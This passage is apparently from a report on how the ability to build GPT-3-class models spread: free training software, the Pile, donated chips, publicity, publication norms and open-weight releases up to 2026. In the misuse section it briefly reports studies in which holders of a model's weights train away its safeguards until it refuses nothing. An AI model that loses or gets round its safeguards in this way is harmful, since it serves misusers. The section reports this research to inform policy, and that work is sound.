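The team estimated that this arrangement would train GPT-3 in 84 days, and that 16 copies on 1,536 chips would take 23 days.

### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Nvidia released Megatron-LM, its software for tensor parallelism, in September 2019. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues had used it to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips (*Megatron-LM*, 2019). The software needed only a few additions to PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, whereas earlier systems had required developers to rewrite their models. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, said that a high-school student with enough money could train such a model using Nvidia's code.

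When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, the chips ran at less than 5 per cent of their theoretical speed. Their solution, ZeRO, became part of Microsoft's free DeepSpeed library. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip stores a full copy of the model's training state, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO divides this data among the chips, which send one another the parts they need. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, this can cut the memory needed on each chip from 120 gigabytes to about 2, but it increases communication by 50 per cent.

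Microsoft combined all three kinds of parallelism in DeepSpeed in September 2020, and Nvidia did the same in Megatron-LM by April 2021. Less than a year after the GPT-3 paper, anyone could download software that could train a model the size of GPT-3. Narayanan and colleagues found that their method trained such a model three times faster than ZeRO alone on 1,536 chips, but only slightly faster on 384. They did not test ZeRO with tensor parallelism, a combination many developers later used.

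| Software | Who made it | Models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | Nvidia and Microsoft | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM |
| Megatron-LM and Meta's own code | Nvidia and Meta | OPT-175B |
| JAX, with Haiku or T5X | Google and DeepMind | Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM |
| MindSpore | Huawei | PanGu-α |
| PaddlePaddle | Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |

Black told Cottier that the free tools Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to extend, but that Megatron-LM ran very fast and he was glad to have both. The tools also contained know-how missing from the GPT-3 paper. Nvidia's Megatron-LM code included an example script for training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues used its settings for OPT's random starting values.

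Free software also influenced which models people built, by making it easier to build another dense model like GPT-3 than to try something different. Le Scao and colleagues say BigScience considered only designs that public software supported reasonably well. It ruled out sparse models partly because no widely used software could train them at scale on GPUs.

### Why give the software away?

Nvidia published its Megatron-LM software but not the weights of the 8.3-billion-parameter model it had trained. As with Megatron-Turing NLG, sharing the software helped Nvidia to sell chips, but releasing the weights might have reduced demand for them. Some of the software's fastest routines ran only on Nvidia's chips.

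Other chip makers also benefited from the software shared by Nvidia and others. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* (Lockwood, 2024) describes how researchers adapted the combined Megatron-DeepSpeed software to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Habana, another chip maker, offers its own version of DeepSpeed for use with Megatron-LM.

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, yet its DeepSpeed engineers spent many weeks helping to build BLOOM, which anyone could download. One of them, Olatunji Ruwase, wrote the code that let BLOOM train in the bfloat16 number format. Microsoft rented out chips through its cloud, so it could profit from other people's models as well as from OpenAI's, but its researchers may simply have decided to help. Hugging Face also thanks Nvidia's engineers for answering many questions.

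### The Pile in other people's models

EleutherAI, a volunteer project, published the Pile in January 2021 to train its own models, but three companies were soon using it to train much larger ones. AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1 that August, and later confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained the model on the Pile. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October with Megatron-Turing NLG. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 sources of training text, including 11 from the Pile that supplied about 61 per cent of the text used in training. Another 29 per cent came from web pages that the two companies had processed much as EleutherAI had processed its own.

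Meta used only part of the Pile for OPT and advised later users to remove more of the duplicates. YaLM-100B and GLM-130B also used data from the Pile in 2022. AI21 still named the Pile as one of its two sources of public data in late 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*.

### What the missing parts cost

Cottier estimated how much sooner developers would have finished their models if they had not had to produce some of the code and data themselves. If code for training GPT-3 had been published, EleutherAI would have completed GPT-NeoX-20B two months earlier (with a 90 per cent range of one to six months) and Meta would have completed OPT-175B two weeks earlier (one to six weeks). EleutherAI also lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one, which delayed it by a further four weeks (one to ten).

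Cottier's estimates for the code and the data are informed guesses. Cottier based the code estimate on how long each project had lasted. EleutherAI's part-time volunteers had worked on their software for more than a year, while Meta's logbook covered about 11 weeks of work by full-time staff. The data estimate was based mainly on the several days it took to remove duplicates from part of the Pile, which suggested that the whole job took at least ten times as long.

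If the estimates for EleutherAI refer to a delay in finishing the model, they are probably too high. By the middle of 2021 the group had the Pile and, by its own account, working code. Better code would have saved the volunteers a lot of work, but they would still have had to wait for CoreWeave's cluster. The missing parts may have delayed GPT-Neo and GPT-J more, because the group trained those on chips it already had.

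### Donated chips

Free software saved labour, but somebody still had to pay for computing. In four cases, an outside organisation provided at least part of the computing.

| Donor | Recipient | Computing | What the donor stood to gain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | EleutherAI | Time on TPUs | Feedback and published examples | GPT-J |
| CoreWeave | EleutherAI | 96 A100s | A test of its hardware, publicity and early sales | GPT-NeoX-20B |
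| French state | BigScience | Supercomputer time worth about €3 million | A result for its national AI strategy | BLOOM |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Baidu | Huawei chips | A large model trained partly on Chinese chips | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |

Google and CoreWeave donated computing partly in return for advertising and expertise. Gokaslan, who had used Google's scheme for the GPT-2 copy, thought Google wanted more research papers to rely on TPUs because companies building on that work would have to pay for the chips. CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers, according to Leahy, so EleutherAI's volunteers worked out what hardware it needed for training large models.

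BLOOM's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the contributors' organisations as funders alongside the French state and Hugging Face. The project needed both a grant of computing time and people who knew how to use it.

The donations gave researchers large models they could examine, but produced no serious new rival to the leading companies. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B fell short of GPT-3. BLOOM was in GPT-3's class, but it arrived more than two years later, and Google had by then trained PaLM with over six times as much compute as BLOOM. In China, the donation went to a large company that could already train big models, so it did little to add new developers.

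The donations also helped people gain experience. Two of EleutherAI's main contributors later joined OpenAI, a leading laboratory, which benefited from some of that experience. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI shows what larger support could achieve, though Microsoft expected a return and received a licence to GPT-3.

### The diffusion cascade

Cottier calls the combined effect of shared parts a diffusion cascade. It begins when one developer has a model that nobody else can use or fully knows how to build. Other developers then publish software, data, smaller models and details of their methods. Each release gives the next developer something they lacked, so the ability to build the model spreads even though the original stays private.

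Cottier rated how much each kind of release had sped up the spread of large language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Software tools got a 5, details accumulated from research papers a 4, and datasets and smaller models a 3 each. These ratings are personal judgements, but the high score for software is consistent with the use of Megatron-LM by five of the models in the table above.

If the theory is right, shared resources should have made little difference to the leading laboratories, which had their own. The timing of Gopher supports this, since DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, before EleutherAI published the Pile and Nvidia released its improved software. Cottier was also 90 per cent confident that the code behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up future models by top developers by no more than a month.

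There is mixed evidence for the expectation that small groups benefited most. EleutherAI could hardly have trained a 20-billion-parameter model without Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, but it never reached GPT-3's level because it lacked enough chips. BigScience did reach that level, with a public supercomputer and help from several companies. AI21 Labs reached it almost a year earlier, using the same free software and EleutherAI's data. For building GPT-3-class models, the shared software and data seem to have been most useful to developers that could obtain the chips but had few engineers.

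It is harder to say whether any of these developers would have failed without the shared resources. Meta would probably have lost only weeks. Huawei and Baidu wrote their own software and still trained models with more than 200 billion parameters, though Huawei stopped training early. AI21 might also have succeeded with more time and money.

Small groups gained more once they could start from a finished model. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) describes a team that trained BLOOM further in Traditional Chinese, which it handled poorly. The team used software that Nvidia had written and that Microsoft, then BigScience, had modified. It needed only eight workstation graphics cards to train the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

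## Publicity, secrecy and the reasons for publishing or withholding

GPT-3's fame may have helped persuade other developers that a similar model was worth building. Public interest surged in July 2020, when people with access to OpenAI's API began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The paper published in May had not made the model famous. In one demonstration, the developer Sharif Shameem described a web page in plain English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. On 19 July Altman wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes.

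OpenAI had tried to keep the paper low-key. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on interviews with AI researchers, Toby Shevlane reports that the team avoided attention-grabbing language and discussed the model's weaknesses. But users wrote their own posts, with examples that were much easier to understand than a long technical paper.

Withholding a model could also attract attention to it. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth by withholding it, which made copying it "much cooler". Google had lent Leahy chips for his attempt to copy it, and the publicity seems to have made the company nervous. When Google later lent chips to the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, it asked them to release their model quietly.

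Cottier also found that searches for GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, at about a third of China's share, and the United States seventeenth, at about a ninth. Developers in China and South Korea were among the first to announce models of a similar size, so search interest and model development may be linked. But China blocks Google, and the few people there who use it are probably unusually interested in foreign technology.

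### Did GPT-3 arrive early?

Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. To support this ranking, Cottier first tried to gauge how surprising GPT-3 was by making three estimates of when experts would otherwise have expected such a model.

| Method | Expected date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Weight |
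|---|---|---|---|
| When a typical large AI model would use as much training compute as GPT-3 | June 2022 | 25 | 30 per cent |
| When a typical large AI model would use a tenth as much | July 2020 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20 per cent |

The weighted average is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

Cottier concluded from three estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17 months. The first two use Epoch AI's data on the growth of training compute, and the second also allows for leading models often using about ten times the compute predicted by the trend for their date. The third comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large language models about a year sooner.

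The estimates behind the average differ widely. Cottier acknowledges that the first is probably too late, because it is based on typical models and GPT-3 was exceptionally expensive. The other two average about five months. The first two estimates also use the same data, so an error in one is likely to affect the other, and Cottier acknowledges that the true range should be wider.

One of Cottier's own data points suggests that GPT-3's compute was less surprising than the headline figure implies. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that had taken about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than a third of GPT-3's total. GPT-3's abilities were more surprising, since a single model handled many tasks without further training.

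Cottier then guessed that GPT-3 had brought forward work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Cottier based this on the surprise estimate, the publicity and comments from three people. One of them was the researcher whose opinion had already supplied a fifth of the surprise estimate, so the same remark was counted twice. Irving, who had described an "organizational push" at DeepMind, did not say whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or earlier private knowledge of the model. Turc thought that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale but could not guess when.

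The timing of the announcements is better evidence. No rival disclosed a comparable model for a year after the GPT-3 paper, and then several did within months. A year was more than enough time to build one, so many of these projects probably began after their developers saw GPT-3. DeepMind is the main exception, since it was already preparing larger models when the paper came out.

### Publicity or predictable returns

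Ganguli and colleagues attribute the same rush to scaling laws and prestige, and give publicity no special role. In their view, scaling laws such as the one Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 made training a large model less of a gamble and more like an engineering project. A company could calculate how much compute a given improvement would take and compare the cost with the income it expected, which made the spending easier to justify inside a large organisation. A large model also brought prestige, which helped its developer recruit scarce researchers, sell unrelated services or appeal to national pride. Several members of the team had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so they knew how one laboratory had made such a decision. They inferred other developers' motives mainly from what those developers announced.

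Predictable scaling and publicity probably reinforced each other. The scaling laws predicted how far a model's average error would fall, but not which new abilities would appear. According to Ganguli and colleagues, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right and the full model 80 per cent. A manager who doubted that a slightly lower error was worth several million dollars could learn more from watching GPT-3 write a working web page than from the scaling laws.

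It is hard to say which of the two mattered more, because the scaling laws, the GPT-3 paper and the API demonstrations all appeared within about six months.

### Publishing the method but not the model

All nine developers in Cottier's case studies published their model's design and main training settings, but five did not release their training code, and only EleutherAI released its full dataset. Until Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers, no developer of a GPT-3-class model was known to have given outsiders the weights.

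OpenAI's disclosure of GPT-3's settings was useful to developers copying the model because finding good settings usually means training many smaller models and looking for a pattern. Cottier estimated that the disclosure saved such a developer 8 per cent of its total computing cost, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent.

The estimate began with Cottier's own guess that the search for settings takes 35 per cent of a project's computing. A researcher who had trained large models at a company put it at about 10 per cent. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times as much weight:

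(35 + 3 × 10) ÷ 4 ≈ 16 per cent

Cottier then halved the result, because a developer trying to replicate GPT-3 without its settings could have started from those of other published models. For a project that cost as much as OPT-175B, the saving is about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million). Cottier also guessed that EleutherAI finished its 20-billion-parameter model two weeks sooner (zero to six weeks) because it could work out a learning rate from GPT-3's.

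These savings are modest and rest on one expert's rough figure and Cottier's intuition. They also leave out the most valuable information in the paper, that the design worked. A company that copied the design was much less likely to spend millions of dollars on a model that failed.

Cottier's best guess is that laboratories published their methods partly because openness was the norm in their field, and partly because other researchers trust a result more when they can see how a team got it. Publishing also helped with recruitment, because good researchers want credit for their work and prefer employers that let them publish it.

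A survey from shortly before GPT-3 suggests that publishing methods was a strong norm. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three items from a list of seven. Of those asked about each item, 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought the same of the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers.

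OpenAI, DeepMind and Google were therefore doing roughly what their profession expected when they published their methods and withheld their weights. The survey cannot show that the norm caused their behaviour, since commercial interest would have led them to withhold the weights anyway. It also dates from September and October 2019, during the argument over GPT-2, and only 17 per cent of the researchers who received it took part. Respondents also showed some caution about publishing at all, with 59 per cent agreeing that institutions should discuss the ethical consequences of research before releasing it.

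### Holding back the paper

A laboratory that wanted to slow its rivals without giving up the credit could delay its paper. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published, and that testing the model and writing the paper took about three months. That leaves a delay of about four months. By a similar calculation, DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher nine months earlier.

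The allowance of three months may be too short, because Meta was keen to share OPT-175B and still took four months from the end of training to release the paper. With an allowance of four months, the two delays would be three and eight months.

A senior OpenAI employee confirmed to Shevlane that the company had waited to publish, saying that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out". The employee presented the delay as something OpenAI could do for people who worried that the company was speeding up dangerous AI, but thought that a few months "doesn't really count". Waiting was also stressful, because a rival that published first would have taken the credit. Cottier infers that caution was also one reason DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper, although DeepMind did not say so.

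If Cottier's date for GPT-3 is right, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. Outsiders who counted from the publication of the GPT-3 paper would have put the gap at seven months.

OpenAI may have worried too much about losing the race. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months (range: 1 to 18) to discover something equivalent. However, keeping a project completely secret was difficult. In February 2020, MIT Technology Review described an OpenAI system that learned from both images and text. The system was apparently DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI announced 11 months later, or a forerunner of it.

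### Misuse and the case for scrutiny

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights partly because it could not recall them if people misused them. Later research strengthened this argument. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that people who hold a model's weights can train away its safeguards until it no longer refuses any request. A company that sells access can fix such a weakness for everyone at once, but a developer cannot do so after publishing the weights.

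Supporters of release reply that the people who defend against misuse need the models too. In 2019 Rowan Zellers, then at the University of Washington, led a team that built Grover, a model that could write fake news and detect it. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," Zellers told Shevlane. He argued that researchers who could not study such models would have no defense when somebody else built a better one. At first he gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it by email, and he looked up their names on Google before sharing it.

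Grover also shows how hard it is to help defenders without helping attackers. The team published the detector, an adapted version of the generator, and Shevlane suggests that an attacker might have been able to turn it back into a generator. Zellers was not worried, because the detector worked well on Grover's own articles. But the detector could do little about text that nobody checked, such as a fraudulent email.

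The case for scrutiny has become stronger since then. Lee and colleagues list studies in which outsiders used open models to inspect training data, develop safer ways of fine-tuning and discover that some safeguards were easy to break. Small models are a poor substitute for large ones in this work, since Ganguli and colleagues found that some abilities appear only in large models and that larger models produced more toxic text. They recommended shared computing for academics, and that companies have people attack a model before its release and publish what they learn, but they did not conclude that companies should publish their models' weights.

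### Racing and the norm of caution

People who feared much more powerful AI objected to release for a different reason, which Leahy heard in 2019 after announcing a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy and described how governments might use such a model for propaganda, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy accepted the point but still intended to publish.

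Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, then made a different argument. He thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a laboratory might one day build something dangerous and want time to make it safe. The laboratory would be less likely to wait, he argued, if other researchers habitually mocked or undercut anyone who was cautious. Leahy changed his mind immediately because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

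The same argument had less effect on companies. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce published a model called CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to direct. Salesforce's researchers said that publication would let others check their results and help people combat misuse. They also thought that voluntary restraint by scientists was an inadequate way to govern AI. They consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from companies and civil society, but did not consult OpenAI's policy team. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the company's decision to release the full GPT-2 that November.

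Withholding a model works only if everyone who can build it agrees to withhold it. Some companies followed OpenAI's lead for a while. AI21 Labs trained a model similar to GPT-2 and kept to OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it disagreed with them about the danger. According to an OpenAI employee, Nvidia may have withheld the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model partly to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to withhold them.

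Publishing a model's weights mainly raises the risk of misuse. Publishing its method mainly helps rival laboratories, which gain little from the weights of a model weaker than their own. Cottier therefore guesses that OPT-175B and BLOOM, which came two years after GPT-3, brought forward progress on practical tasks by only half a month (zero to two months) and had no significant effect on the basic abilities of the best models. OpenAI published GPT-3's method and sold access to the model, which limited misuse but did much less to discourage a race. EleutherAI had similarly blamed the GPT-3 paper for most of the damage.

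### Who gains power from a release

BigScience, EleutherAI and Meta all objected to a few companies deciding who could study or use the most capable models. Critics of open release respond that it shares less power than it appears to. Lee and colleagues cite one study arguing that most releases do nothing to share profits or control, and another arguing that even a completely open model leaves research and development to organisations with their own data centres.

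The critics are largely right about who gets to build models. Anyone could download BLOOM, but hardly any of those who did could have trained it. A release does give people more control over how they use a model, though. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, freedom from a provider's restrictions and the assurance that a model would not change or disappear. AI Dungeon's players might have valued the same things in 2021. Forum members also complained that the software was hard to learn and that commercial models were often better. Because they had chosen to join such a forum, they probably care more about control than most users do.

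In May 2022, the month Meta announced OPT-175B, the Stanford researchers Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that each developer was making up its own rules. They proposed a review board as a way to settle disputes over release case by case. A developer would tell the board which models it could share and which questions about them seemed most urgent. Outside researchers would then submit proposals explaining what access they needed and how they would handle the risks. The board would review each proposal and advise the developer, and shared norms would gradually emerge from its recommendations.

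The developer would still have made the final decision, which made the plan easier for companies to accept but left researchers with no remedy if a company refused. The three companies that published joint principles a month later did not commit to such a board. When Liang and Bommasani tested models for HELM later that year, their access to private ones still depended on each owner's goodwill.

### The forecasts of 2022

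In December 2022 Cottier made several forecasts about what developers would publish. Four years later, most of them look good.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The three leading developers would publish less on average than in 2022 | 70 per cent | Right about methods and weights |
| Google would openly publish fewer of its best language models | 65 per cent | Right about its strongest models, though it releases smaller ones |
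| For five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately share its models | 70 per cent | Right so far |
| After five years, this sharing would fall sharply, because the leaders were too far ahead or release had become too risky | More than 50 per cent | Too early to judge |

The first forecast began to come true within three months, when OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Outsiders could no longer calculate the training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 67 times GPT-3's total, but has no estimate for most of the later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

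The leaders did open their models to more users, although fewer people knew how the developers had built them. In 2022 the public could not use PaLM at all, but by 2026 anyone in a supported country could pay to use Google's best publicly announced Gemini models. Google also released the weights of a family of smaller models called Gemma.

Meta contributed most to the reaction that Cottier expected. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers, as it had with OPT-175B. The largest model took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, well above GPT-3's total, and Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Cottier had found no leak of a GPT-3-class model up to the end of 2022. The LLaMA leak showed that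 a gated download offers little protection once hundreds of people have the file.

Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In July 2023 it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek later released open models too.

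On 5 August 2025, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, one of its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Two days later it released GPT-5, which it kept on its own servers. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and gpt-oss-120b scores 141. This fits the forecast that leading developers would keep their strongest models closed.

Cottier had named Meta as a developer that might keep up with the leaders and continue sharing its models. By April 2026 Meta was offering a new model, Muse Spark, only through an API, and Chinese companies had released the strongest open models. American companies had not abandoned open weights, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory returned to them that summer, and that the US government debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

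The latest measure of how far open models trail closed ones is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. For each of the best open models, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of test results. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and it will fall further behind each day until a better open model replaces it.

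Other measures from 2026 give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January, up from three months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that open models had reached the computer security level of the best closed models from half a year earlier.

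All of these gaps are within the year that Cottier's third forecast allowed, and much shorter than the 25 months between the GPT-3 paper and the release of YaLM-100B. But they cover only closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached the same scores earlier with a private model. DeepMind, for example, kept Gopher secret for a year.
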